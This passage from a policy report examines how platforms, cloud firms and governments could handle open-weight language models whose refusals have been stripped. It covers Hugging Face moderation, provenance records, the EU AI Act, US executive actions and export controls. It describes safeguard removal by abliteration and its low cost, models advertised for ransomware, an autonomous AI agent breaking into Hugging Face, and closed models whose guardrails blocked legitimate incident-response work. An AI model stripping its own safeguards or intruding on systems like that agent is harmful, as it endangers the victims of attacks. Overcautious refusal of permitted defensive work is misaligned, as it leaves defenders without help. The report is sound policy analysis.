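But a second model above the ceiling may still add to what attackers can do. Wallace and colleagues mention that models with similar scores can differ in how easy they are to run or fine-tune and in how often they make things up. A version that runs on cheaper hardware could give many more people the same ability. The second developer should therefore have to show that its model adds little in these respects as well. The comparison should use both models altered as an attacker would alter them. If the developer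 can show this, holding the model back would achieve little. The first developer to cross the ceiling cannot make this argument, because no comparable open-weight model exists yet.

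## Hosting platforms, service providers and community norms

A developer gives up control of a model when it publishes the weights, but a modified copy usually passes through other companies before anyone uses it. Someone removes the refusals from a new release and uploads the result to a repository, a site that stores models for others to download. Other people upload compressed copies. A user then runs a copy on their own computer or on a machine rented from a cloud company, or pays an inference provider that already runs one.

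| Intermediary | What it can observe | What it can do | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repository | Files, descriptions, uploaders, download counts | Remove, hide or restrict a model, suspend the uploader | Everything after the download, and copies elsewhere |
| Inference provider | Requests, answers and customers | Filter, keep logs, close accounts, decline to carry a model | People who run the model themselves |
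| Cloud company | Who rents machines, and how many | Check identities, respond to complaints, close accounts | Usually what a customer's model is doing, and anyone with their own hardware |
| Payment firm | Who sells to whom | Stop serving a seller | Free downloads |

Inference providers have the most information, because every request passes through their machines. They have hosted few modified models so far. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* found one modified model among the 529 available in October 2025 on a large service that resells access to many providers. Providers could probably do more good by adding filters to official models that refuse very little, such as GLM-5.2, because an attacker who wants help with hacking doesn't need a modified version of such a model.

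### How Hugging Face treats modified models

Hugging Face is the main repository for open-weight models. Huang (2026), in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, counts more than 18 million users and 3 million models. Hugging Face bans content "designed to" damage systems or gain unauthorised access to them, and content that "attempts to transmit or generate malicious code", according to ConductAtlas' *Platform Abuse and Security Violations*, part of an archive of companies' terms. The same list covers spam and cryptocurrency mining, so Hugging Face may have written the rule with infected files in mind.

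This rule is hard to apply to a model without refusals. The model will write malicious code if someone asks, but as Stokel-Walker points out, a model whose safeguards have been removed wasn't necessarily designed for attacks. The person who removed them may have wanted help with violent fiction.

In early October 2026 Hugging Face took down a modified model that its uploader had explicitly marketed for offensive hacking. Other models from the same uploader stayed up, including a second modified version of the same original that, according to the uploader, refused only 7.5% of harmful requests. Models from other people also stayed up with equally explicit descriptions. The makers of one claimed to have tested it by having it produce working ransomware. Hugging Face did not respond when Stokel-Walker asked why it had removed one model and not the others.

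One possible explanation is that Hugging Face acts mainly on complaints, since nobody could review 3 million models by hand. According to Hugging Face's *Moderation*, reporting a model opens a public discussion. This lets the uploader reply, but it also draws attention to the model, and some people won't want to publicly accuse a stranger of helping criminals.

Hugging Face could do more under its existing policy. ConductAtlas' *Discretionary ML-Related Content Moderation* describes a clause that lets the company moderate other kinds of content when advances in AI create new risks. ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy* records another clause, which requires uploaders to minimise the risk that their content "could be used" to generate child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material. ConductAtlas labels this as a duty on Australian users. "Could be used" is much broader than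 "designed to", and a language model that refuses nothing could write terrorist propaganda whatever its maker intended. If Hugging Face applied that standard strictly to everyone, few modified language models would pass.

Hugging Face's *Announcing our new Community Policy* makes consent the policy's central value, applying it to what users see and to how the site represents people's identities. Consent works well as a test for sexual deepfakes, because the person pictured has not agreed to the image. It helps little with hacking, where the person who downloads the model consents to everything and the eventual victim has no connection with the site.

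Enforcement is patchy even for deepfakes. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* found dozens of models explicitly made to generate pornographic images of female celebrities, all of which breached the policy. *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes* (Moon, 2026) covered a further investigation in July 2026.

Stokel-Walker thinks these questions have become more pressing since Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face. Huang, who runs Nvidia, announced the deal, worth about $12.93 billion, on September 3, 2026. Tech.eu's *Nvidia confirms $12.93BN purchase of Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the companies expect to close it in the first half of 2027.

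The effect on moderation is hard to predict. Nvidia sells the chips many people use to run open models, so it gains when more people run them. Huang has promised the site will keep supporting open-weight models "from every model builder". But Nvidia can afford far more moderators than Hugging Face can, and has more to lose if a serious attack is traced to a model on its site.

### Where a platform could draw a line

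A platform could ban models according to how someone changed them, how the uploader markets them, or what they can do.

A ban on removing refusals would be the simplest rule to state. A platform could check for violations by giving the original and modified models the same questions. But the ban would treat a weak model from 2023 the same as a new one that can break into a company network, and it would not cover official releases that have few refusals. It would also apply to people who had accidentally weakened a model's refusals while fine-tuning it for ordinary work.

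A rule about marketing is easier to enforce, because a moderator only has to read the description. Such a rule seems the most likely basis for the October removal, though Hugging Face clearly did not apply it to every model. Uploaders can get around the rule by rewriting the description, but it still has some value. An advertisement for a ransomware assistant helps would-be criminals find what to download, and legitimate users lose little if the site takes it down.

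GitHub, which hosts software code, has long had a similar problem with programs that both attackers and defenders use. Its *Acceptable Use Policies* ban content that directly supports unlawful attacks already causing harm, if the content had no legitimate purpose beforehand. In *Active Malware or Exploits*, GitHub says that when it restricts security research, it contacts the project's owners, keeps restrictions temporary where it can and offers an appeal.

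This approach suits an exploit, which becomes less dangerous as people patch the flaw it uses, but a model that can write new exploits stays dangerous after any one flaw is patched. Hardly any model would meet GitHub's test either, because nobody can observe the attacks that a downloaded model has helped with.

A model's capabilities are closest to the harm that people worry about, but a platform has to test for them. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* suggests that much of this testing could be automated. In its tests, 20 modified models complied with an average of 80% of a set of unsafe requests, while five unmodified models complied with 19.2%. An AI judge, GPT-5, agreed with human raters on 99.3% of the answers, and an open-weight judge agreed on 94%. The volume also looks manageable, as ThreatDown counted 822 new models without guardrails in the busiest month, or about 27 a day.

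Choosing the threshold is the hard part. One of the five unmodified models complied with 39% of the requests, so a strict limit on compliance would remove some official releases. Compliance also doesn't measure skill. Abliteration changes a model's abilities very little, so a platform could roughly estimate skill from the original model's published test scores and restrict only modified versions of the most capable models.

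That would focus the effort where the marginal risk is highest. But it would be odd to restrict a modified version of GLM-5.3 because of the risk of hacking while offering the official version to everybody, since Irregular found that the official version refused none of its attack scenarios. To be consistent, a platform would have to restrict some official releases too, which would bring it into conflict with the developers whose models attract its users.

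### Gates, records and customer checks

Platforms have options between hosting a model without restrictions and deleting it. Hugging Face can lower content in its rankings, according to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face may unrank Content*. Users may also have to meet conditions before they download a model, and one of the modified models that Stokel-Walker found already has such conditions. Accepting terms with a click will not stop a criminal, which leaves open what stricter conditions would add.

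An age check could keep some children away from these models, which may matter for more than pornography. In the NPR report that Michigan Public carried, Samuel Hunter, a scientist at a US counterterrorism research centre, said he was most worried by how cheerfully some modified models encourage a user who mentions building a bomb, especially if the user has nobody else to talk to. But an age check doesn't stop adults, and once a model is on a family computer, anyone who uses the computer can open it.

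An identity check is stronger because it leaves a record for investigators. But it would put off some people who want privacy for good reasons, such as journalists and patients. It also controls access to only one copy of a model. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* notes that third parties who upload copies of a model to Hugging Face often drop the login requirement the original developer set.

A provenance record states where a model came from and what people have done to it. A basic version would work like this.

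1. The repository calculates a fingerprint from the model's file, a short code that changes if any part of the file changes.
2. The uploader signs a statement that links the fingerprint to their account, the original model and the kind of modification.
3. Anyone who downloads the file recalculates the fingerprint and checks that it matches.

People who use modified models have their own reason to want platforms to moderate uploads. Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, reports that a security researcher scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on November 26, 2026 and found five that carried malicious code. People had downloaded them 2,428 times. One account had labelled its two models "uncensored", evidently as bait, and hidden a Windows program at the end of each file. Hugging Face disabled all five, but a copy of one remained available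 on another service. Attackers had used fake accounts before this. OODA Loop's *Hackers Have Uploaded Thousands of Malicious Files to Hugging Face Repository* describes a model that falsely claimed to come from the genetic testing company 23andMe and searched users' machines for passwords.

The scan also shows that someone can check an entire repository for hidden programs in a day. Finding out which requests each model would comply with takes much longer.

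Provenance records are much less effective against people who want to avoid them. Compressing a model changes its fingerprint, and two thirds of the repositories in the September 2026 count of modified models were compressed copies. A platform that blocked one fingerprint would miss every other version. A model also runs just as well on a private machine without any record. Casper and colleagues list model tracing as an open technical problem. They also note that open models often pass between many parties in several countries, which makes it hard to decide who is accountable for what a model does.

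The idea of checking large customers comes from banks, which have to know who their clients are. A cloud company could ask anyone renting a large number of high-end chips to prove their identity and explain what the chips are for. This is worthwhile because most people who want to run the biggest models have to rent hardware. A model with 2.8 trillion weights takes up about 1.4 terabytes even when compressed to half a byte per weight, far more than a home computer can hold in memory.

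Such checks miss anyone who owns enough hardware, and criminals can evade them by renting through a front company. They also miss models that fit on a laptop, so as small models get better, cloud companies will be able to check a shrinking share of the dangerous ones. Encrypted virtual machines make checking harder still, because they prevent the host from reading what a customer is running.

### Whether moderation only moves the files

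A common objection is that a model removed from one site will reappear on another. The best evidence comes from Civitai, a site for sharing image models, which banned models of real people in May 2025. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that the ban followed pressure from payment processors. Researchers at the University of Zurich found that Civitai had deleted at least 50,000 such models. About 5,000 of them turned up on Hugging Face.

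The objection is partly right, because users did save the files and upload them elsewhere, and Hugging Face did not answer 404 Media's questions about whether it would moderate them. But at most a tenth of the deleted models had moved to the most obvious alternative. Others may have gone to less visible places or stayed on people's own machines, where those people could still use them. Most of the collection had become harder for new users to find.

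Much of this displacement was also avoidable, since the files moved to Hugging Face, whose policy forbids sexual content made without consent. If Hugging Face had used the researchers' list of deleted models to block uploads, people would have had to find a smaller, less convenient platform.

The case also shows how much influence payment firms have over a site that needs income. They would have the same influence over a start-up that sells access to a modified model, but almost none over a hobbyist who gives models away. A card company worried about its reputation may cut off lawful businesses along with harmful ones.

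Removing modified language models from platforms is probably less effective than removing image models of real people. Each of the deleted image models depicted one person, so removing it could help that person even if thousands of others survived. Modified language models are largely interchangeable, so one good copy is enough for everyone, and making another can take a few minutes. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, the developer of one popular removal tool, told NPR that he was working to keep it available if platforms such as Hugging Face took modified models down.

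*Uncensored AI in the Wild* counted 1,303 accounts that offered modified models, and the top 20 were responsible for 85.8% of recorded downloads. If Hugging Face removed those 20, total downloads would fall by about 77% if a tenth of their downloads moved elsewhere, but by less than 9% if nine tenths did. Nobody has measured what share of downloads would move for language models.

Moderation is likely to work best on the largest models, which are also the ones that cause most concern, because large files are harder to share without a hosting platform. The 226,310 repositories in one popular compressed format hold 2.56 petabytes, according to Faisal, or about 11 gigabytes each on average. People can easily share a file of that size without Hugging Face, but someone has to pay to store a 1.4-terabyte file and send it to thousands of strangers.

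Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, makes a similar distinction in Stokel-Walker's article. He accepts that determined criminals can remove safeguards themselves, but thinks that is different from offering the modified models to everyone. Moderation can reduce the number of people who come across these models, though it won't stop those who are determined to get one.

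### Refusals as censorship

Platforms can enforce a rule more easily if most people who upload models agree with it, and many currently don't. Weidmann describes removing refusals as removing censorship. He told Stokel-Walker that it turns a model into nothing more than "an answering machine". In an NPR interview, he compared AI to a search engine and objected that very few companies decide what it may say. He also argued that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, they will keep their power permanently.

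Some refusals are political censorship. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* includes a request for a poem praising Tibetan independence or Taiwan's sovereignty among its unsafe requests because Chinese rules restrict such content. Someone in Taipei who modifies a Chinese model to write such a poem does not make anyone less safe.

Weidmann's case is much weaker for biological weapons or ransomware. Few people outside the big AI companies want those requests answered either, so the companies are hardly imposing an unusual opinion by refusing them. In Anthropic's test, GLM-5.3 spent a day combining software flaws into an attack, which a search engine doesn't do. And a person who publishes a model without refusals decides for everyone it might be used against, which is what Weidmann criticises the companies for doing.

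Developers who remove safeguards also cite research to justify their work. *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026) reports Weidmann's claim that legitimate research accounts for most of the demand. Nobody can check this, since the models run on private machines. The reported examples of misuse are just as anecdotal. They include a user in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have researched explosives with an "uncensored" model.

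Some research does need models without restrictions. Woodward agrees that they help security professionals investigate flaws, and police may use them to simulate terrorist attacks. OpenAI had to remove the refusals from its own model to run its worst-case test. But none of this requires publishing the models for anyone to download. Institutions could share modified models with people they have vetted, although independent researchers would find it harder to get access.

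Andrew Arditi, whose 2024 research provided the scientific basis for abliteration, told Stokel-Walker that he feels "a bit torn" and would like a middle way between models that the developer fully controls and models with almost every limit removed. People could then customise a model without stripping out all its safeguards. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, is more doubtful. She thinks the possible benefits of models without safeguards do not outweigh the risks, because nobody controls a model after its release.

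### When models refuse too much

Hugging Face itself ran into excessive refusals in July 2026, when an autonomous AI agent broke into its systems. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI*, reports that the agent carried out "tens of thousands of automated actions". According to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026), Hugging Face's staff first asked leading closed models to help analyse the attack, but the models' guardrails blocked work on malware and incident response. The staff then ran GLM-5.2 on their own machines. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) adds that this also kept the attacker's data, and the passwords and keys it referred to, inside the company.

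*When Guardrails Go Wrong* presents the episode as a clear example of open models making defence easier. That seems fair, since a company can't wait during a break-in for a supplier to review its model's refusals. The episode is weaker support for models that refuse nothing, because GLM-5.2 as released already refused almost no work of this kind. The defenders needed only a model with narrower refusals, and one was available without modification.

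Refusals like these probably create demand for modified models among people who mean no harm. A security analyst whose requests are refused a few times has a good reason to download a model that never refuses, and may then use it for everything. More users like this make it more rewarding to create and maintain modified models, which criminals can also download. Developers of closed models could reduce this demand by giving verified defenders access to a less restricted version.

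*Uncensored AI in the Wild* proposes training open models more flexibly, so that communities or individuals can adjust them to their own values. A novelist, for example, might switch off the refusals about violence and keep the rest. Fewer people would then have a reason to remove the remaining refusals, though removing them would be no harder than before.

Those who still did would have to decide which refusals to keep and what to publish, and some already set themselves limits. The start-up that sells a model without most of its refusals kept a few of them, and Maiwald and colleagues withheld their retrained protein models. Because so many downloads come from 20 accounts, a platform could talk to most of the important uploaders individually, though some are anonymous. It might ask them to keep a few refusals whose removal almost nobody defends, or to wait before publishing modified versions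 of the most capable new models. Weidmann would presumably decline, and one person who declines can still supply everyone who knows where to find the models.

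## What law can and cannot require

Within their own borders, governments can require developers to test a model before publishing it and can prosecute people who use one to commit a crime. A platform can take down a modified model, but it can't do either of these things. Governments can act when someone develops, releases, modifies, distributes or uses a model, though they generally have less control the further the weights have spread.

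| What the law acts on | Example | Whom it can reach | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developing | Limits on chip sales, safety duties on companies that train large models | Companies with large data centres | Models that already exist |
| Releasing | Tests or a licence before publication | The developer | Developers abroad, copies already public |
| Modifying | Duties or penalties for people who remove safeguards | People who publish what they did | Changes made in private |
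| Distributing | Orders to repositories and cloud companies | Large platforms | Foreign platforms, direct file sharing |
| Using | Bans on government use, ordinary criminal law | Law-abiding organisations, and criminals once police catch them | Criminals before that |

### European duties on the developer

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 mostly regulates the development and release of AI. It covers any developer that makes a model available in the EU, wherever that developer is based.

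The Act excuses open-source developers from some paperwork. If they publish the weights and basic information about the model under a free licence, they need not write technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. The exemption does not apply to a model with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes once training has used more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer of such a model, open or closed, must

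- evaluate it, including with adversarial tests
- assess and reduce systemic risks
- record and report serious incidents
- protect the model and its hardware from attackers.

The last two duties suit open models badly. A developer won't learn about an incident on a stranger's computer unless somebody reports it, and guarding a file that anyone can download achieves little. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice, which helps developers comply with the Act, accepts that they can't easily monitor open models after release. As Özcan and colleagues explain, the Code asks developers to focus on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to the companies that use their models.

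The code also calls for safeguards that withstand attacks such as hostile fine-tuning, and it takes into account how the developer releases the model. No safeguard tested so far would meet this standard for open-weight models if it were read strictly. A developer could more plausibly comply by showing that the model isn't dangerous even without its safeguards.

### Who is responsible for a modified model

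The Act's duties fall on a model's "provider". In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission said that someone who modifies a model becomes a provider if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indicative test it compares computing power:

$$C_{\text{mod}} > \tfrac{1}{3}\,C_{\text{orig}}$$

where C_mod is the computing used for the modification and C_orig is the computing used to train the original model.

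Removing safeguards takes far less computation than the threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ calculations for a model trained with exactly 10²⁵. Removing GLM-5.3's safeguards reportedly cost $1,200. At $4 an hour, that pays for 300 hours on a high-end chip, or about 4 × 10²⁰ calculations if the chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful ones a second. The threshold is roughly 8,000 times higher. Restoring filtered knowledge would normally fall below the threshold too, since Maiwald and colleagues did it for less than half a percent of the cost of training.

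The guideline usefully spares a hospital that adapts a model from the obligations of an AI company. But computing power is a poor measure of how much a modification changes the risk, because abliteration, which removes a model's refusals, uses almost none. Lowering the threshold wouldn't fix this, since harmless fine-tuning often uses more. The threshold is only indicative and doesn't bind the EU's courts, so the Commission could argue that a person who strips a dangerous model of its safeguards is a provider anyway, but it would then be asking a hobbyist to carry out the evaluations expected of a large company.

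In practice, the person who removed the safeguards has very few duties under the Act. The original developer has to anticipate removal but isn't responsible for every altered copy. A company that builds a chatbot on an altered model has duties for the chatbot, but they are light for most uses. Platforms must respond to reports of illegal content, but a model isn't illegal just because it doesn't refuse harmful requests.

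A more proportionate rule would require anyone who deliberately removes the safeguards from a systemic-risk model and publishes the result to disclose the removal and identify the original model. This wouldn't stop a criminal, but it would give platforms a definite rule to enforce.

### The American review of June 2026

The United States has no comparable federal law. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on June 2. The order relies on cooperation, and its opening section rejects "overly burdensome regulation".

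Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* describes a procedure in which federal agencies develop a classified benchmark of hacking ability and decide which results make a model a "covered frontier model". The developer of such a model may give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners, which the developer and the government choose together. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a rejected draft from May allowed 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14.

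The order says it doesn't authorise mandatory licensing for developing or distributing models, as Alston Privacy's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* notes. But ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department used export controls to cut off foreign users from Anthropic's models. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, calls the review voluntary in name only, because a company that doesn't cooperate has to fear similar action.

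Little about the review is public, but MacCarthy reports that it apparently excludes open-weight models. If so, the government isn't checking the models that it couldn't later have switched off. MacCarthy's example is Meta's Muse Spark. Meta disclosed in August that version 1.1, a closed model, had altered an outside company's systems during a security test. Meta planned to publish the weights of version 1.2, and MacCarthy sees no sense in testing the newer model less rigorously just because its weights would be public.

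In September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House commitment to independent audits and stronger internal controls. Duball describes it as a continuation of self-regulation (*White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The companies have until December 31 to hire the auditors, and control standards and board reviews are due in January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). No Chinese developer signed, although most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese (Hedlin, 2026, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*).

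### The July dispute over open weights

In July the American debate turned to whether the government should restrict open models. Mid-month, Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which came close to the leading US models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then raised the possibility of sanctions against Chinese developers, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026). The year before, the Commerce Department had considered putting several of them on its Entity List, a trade blacklist. Kimi K3's release also prompted the industry's letter defending open weights, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

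The letter, which Microsoft published on July 24, calls on the government to widen access to computing power, pay for shared datasets and testing tools, avoid "premature restrictions", and tie protections to "real and demonstrated harms". That standard is reasonable for products that a company can recall, but a government that waits for an open-weight model to cause harm can no longer withdraw it.

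Anthropic was the only frontier developer that declined to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). In a post Anthropic published on July 27, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company had never advocated a ban and that open models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. He argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would protect Anthropic from competition but do nothing about attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

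Amodei proposed three measures instead. The US should keep powerful chips and chipmaking equipment out of China. It should act against industrial-scale distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. And every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, should have to be tested for hacking, biological and alignment risks before release, with weaker models exempt.

He also disputed the letter's claim that broad access helps defenders. He fears that in biology it favours attackers, because a capable model might help someone make a pandemic virus quickly, while developing and distributing a defence takes years.

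Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that critics of such scrutiny, including Trump administration adviser David Sacks, warn of regulatory capture, in which safety rules entrench the largest companies by making it harder for competitors to release models. Amodei's proposal would suit Anthropic, which can afford the tests and sells closed models. The exemption protects universities and small start-ups, but not a newer company trying to release an open model near the frontier.

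Treating open and closed models alike is also difficult. Suppose two models have the same dangerous abilities. The closed one might pass a test because its operator filters requests and watches for misuse. The open one might pass as released but fail once testers removed its refusals, as an attacker would. A realistic test could therefore approve a hosted model and block publication of the same weights. Amodei says whether open models pose more risk should "emerge from testing", which seems right, but supporters of the letter should expect the results to count against some open releases.

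### Congress in December 2026

Members of Congress have proposed stronger powers. A House bill from July would let the government shut down or restrict risky models, according to *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). A shutdown order would stop a hosted model but not the copies people had already downloaded. In September, Senate negotiators drafted a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

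*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals that were under consideration on December 4. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Who tests the models | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models must meet government safety standards |
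| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Developers need approval before release |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |

The power to block a release is the most useful power for open-weight models, because the government can use it while the developer still has the only copies. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect after 18 months, although emergency orders would be available almost immediately. Britain's AI Security Institute estimated that open models were four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking. If that lag persists, open models could close a gap of that size at least twice before the main rules applied.

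The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. This provision suits cases where an agent breaks into a company's systems by mistake better than cases where a criminal removes a model's safeguards and the model does what they ask.

Only the SAFE AI Act has support from both parties, and none of the three is law. Other proposals aim to increase the supply of American open models. One bill would promote them and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). On December 2 the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open weights (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

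The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* (2026) proposes giving leading developers the antitrust protection they want so that they can cooperate on security. In return, they would publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each model passed an independent risk evaluation. More American models would give businesses an alternative to Chinese ones, but they wouldn't reduce what attackers can already download. The schedule would also pressure evaluators to pass each model on time.

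### Whether weights are speech

A law requiring a licence to publish weights would probably face a First Amendment challenge. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) thinks it is unclear whether weights are speech but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections even so.

The closest precedents concern computer code. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. A year later, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, another appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that defeated the copy protection on DVDs. The court accepted that code is speech but allowed the government to regulate what the program did.

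Weights are harder to defend as speech than source code, because nobody can read billions of numbers and learn the developer's ideas from them. But researchers do study weights, and developers deliberately choose what their models will say, which supports treating weights as speech. If courts followed *Corley*, a rule limiting a model's function, such as its ability to build exploits, would have a reasonable chance of being upheld. A rule that made models refuse to express particular opinions would be much more vulnerable, because it would target what the model says.

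The protections a licensing system might need are fairly well established. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required film censors to act quickly, go promptly to court and carry the burden of proof. For model weights, this suggests a short deadline, clear criteria and a fast appeal. The classified benchmark in the June order would be an awkward basis for such a system, because a developer can't easily contest a test it isn't allowed to see.

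### What export controls can reach

*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still reduce these risks, but only at the right chokepoints. A hosting company is one such point. The June directive concerned only foreign users, but it stopped all use of Anthropic's two models because the company couldn't check every user's nationality in real time.

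Law can also restrict the export of unpublished weights. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued export controls on the weights of the most powerful closed models, but the Trump administration abandoned them in May, before companies had to comply. Those controls exempted published weights. American export rules generally don't apply to information that is already public, and even if the government changed this, it couldn't control the copies already abroad.

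The Entity List is a poor tool against foreign open models because it mainly restricts what people send to a company, and downloading a public file sends the company nothing. Z.ai is already on the list, according to a November report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China, which uses the company's older name, Zhipu. Hugging Face, an American company, still ran Z.ai's GLM-5.2 during its own security incident in July. That casts doubt on SiliconANGLE's report that listing the Chinese developers would effectively have barred US companies from using their models without a licence.

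Chips are probably the strongest chokepoint. Amodei argues that China can't build more powerful models than the US without American chips, so controlling those chips also limits models outside US jurisdiction. Such controls work only on future models, because removing the safeguards from an existing model takes very few chips.

### Chinese openness and control

The Chinese government could stop its companies from publishing weights, by law or other means. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) infers that officials didn't consider DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk.

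In July 2026, China's leader, Xi Jinping, called for the country to "encourage open source and openness", which some observers took as full support for open weights. Webster points out that the phrase dates from a 2017 plan, before modern language models, and that Xi also called for "security and controllability" in the same speech. A Chinese regulation on generative AI likewise gives development and security equal emphasis. Webster thinks the government hasn't decided how to balance the two.

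Open release has clearly benefited China. It puts Chinese technology into products around the world, attracts investors and talent, and lets companies short of chips have others run their models. The House committees describe open release as a strategy to make other countries dependent, and quote a State Council instruction to build an open-source ecosystem with "international influence".

Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will end this policy, because the state already monitors the domestic internet closely and the best models need expensive hardware. He thinks a threat of cyberattacks on Chinese interests might end it. When he wrote in mid-August, official testers had rated the top Chinese models well behind the American frontier in hacking. The release of GLM-5.3's weights about two weeks later weakened that reason for tolerance. The House committees say Beijing has reportedly considered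 restricting overseas access to its most advanced models.

China's existing rules would do little about removed safeguards. The 2023 measures on generative AI services apply to open and closed models, but according to Özcan and colleagues they mainly address content control, intellectual property and users' rights.

### Banning a purpose

Britain has taken a narrower approach to AI tools for producing child sexual abuse images. The Crime and Policing Bill, as introduced in February 2025, makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply a tool made or adapted for this purpose. The maximum sentence is five years in prison.

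"Adapt" covers a person who fine-tunes an ordinary image model to produce such material, and "possess" covers a model that police find on a private computer. The definition excludes general image models, even if they could be misused, so artists and researchers can still use them.

Laws against this material can also hinder safety testing, because a tester who gets a model to produce it may have committed a crime by creating the image. In November 2025 the British government proposed letting authorised developers and charities carry out such tests.

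A ban on a purpose works less well when the same tool has many uses. Britain's Computer Misuse Act already makes it a crime to supply a program or data if the supplier intends it to be used in hacking offences or believes that it is likely to be. Weights are data, so someone who advertises a modified model as a ransomware assistant could be breaking this law. It would be much harder to convict someone who removed a model's refusals because they objected to censorship, even if both models were equally useful to a criminal.

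### Whether governments could enforce a ban

MacCarthy argues that mandatory reviews would be ineffective without a ban on models that fail them. He quotes the usual objection from Tony Peng, a reporter who covers AI, that weights spread around the world within minutes, so an American ban would stop legitimate companies and researchers but not bad actors abroad, who could still download the files. MacCarthy replies that opponents of gun control make the same argument, yet many countries have banned guns and become safer.

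The comparison with guns makes the ban look more workable than it is, because guns are much harder to copy than files. Copyright is another of MacCarthy's examples, and decades of enforcement have not kept popular films off file-sharing networks. Child abuse imagery is a closer parallel. People can copy it as easily as weights, and prohibition has not eliminated it, but ordinary platforms remove it and the police can act against people for possession alone.

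MacCarthy also says that bad actors would have to get a banned model from a platform such as Hugging Face or run it on a cloud company's servers, both of which US law can reach. This is mostly true for the largest models, but a smaller model can be downloaded from a foreign site and run on a home computer. MacCarthy acknowledges that facilities and companies outside US jurisdiction are the real enforcement problem.

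A ban is much easier to enforce before a model's weights are published, when one company has them and the government knows where to send the order. Afterwards, the police would have to search private computers to find every copy, which would be hard to justify for any model now public. The government could still prosecute people who openly host or sell the model, which might deter the more casual users.

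### Countries that rely on other people's models

Most countries don't produce leading AI models. In *Where the Weight Lies*, Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026) ask how a ban on open weights would affect digital sovereignty, a country's control over the technology it depends on.

The June directive gives such countries a good reason to worry, although it would not have affected a ministry in Nairobi running an open-weight model on its own servers. Open weights cannot be recalled, which makes them hard to regulate but also protects such users from decisions made in Washington or Beijing.

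This independence is temporary, because the ministry relies on others to publish the next model. If the United States licensed open releases and China restricted overseas access, the ministry's copy would keep working but fall further behind. The House committees fear that American businesses are in a similar position with Chinese models. They compare this reliance to the earlier use of Chinese telecoms equipment, which Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace.

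Some governments are already restricting use. Shortly before a conference in November, the US government ordered federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products, according to Tao (2026) in *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Such an order may protect the agencies' data and systems, but not from an attacker who uses DeepSeek's models.

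A model's release can also harm countries that had no say in it. The House committees cite public reports of breaches at several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions in September and October 2026. The attacker reportedly used an open-source hacking tool developed in China and powered by a DeepSeek model.

### What an agreement would need to contain

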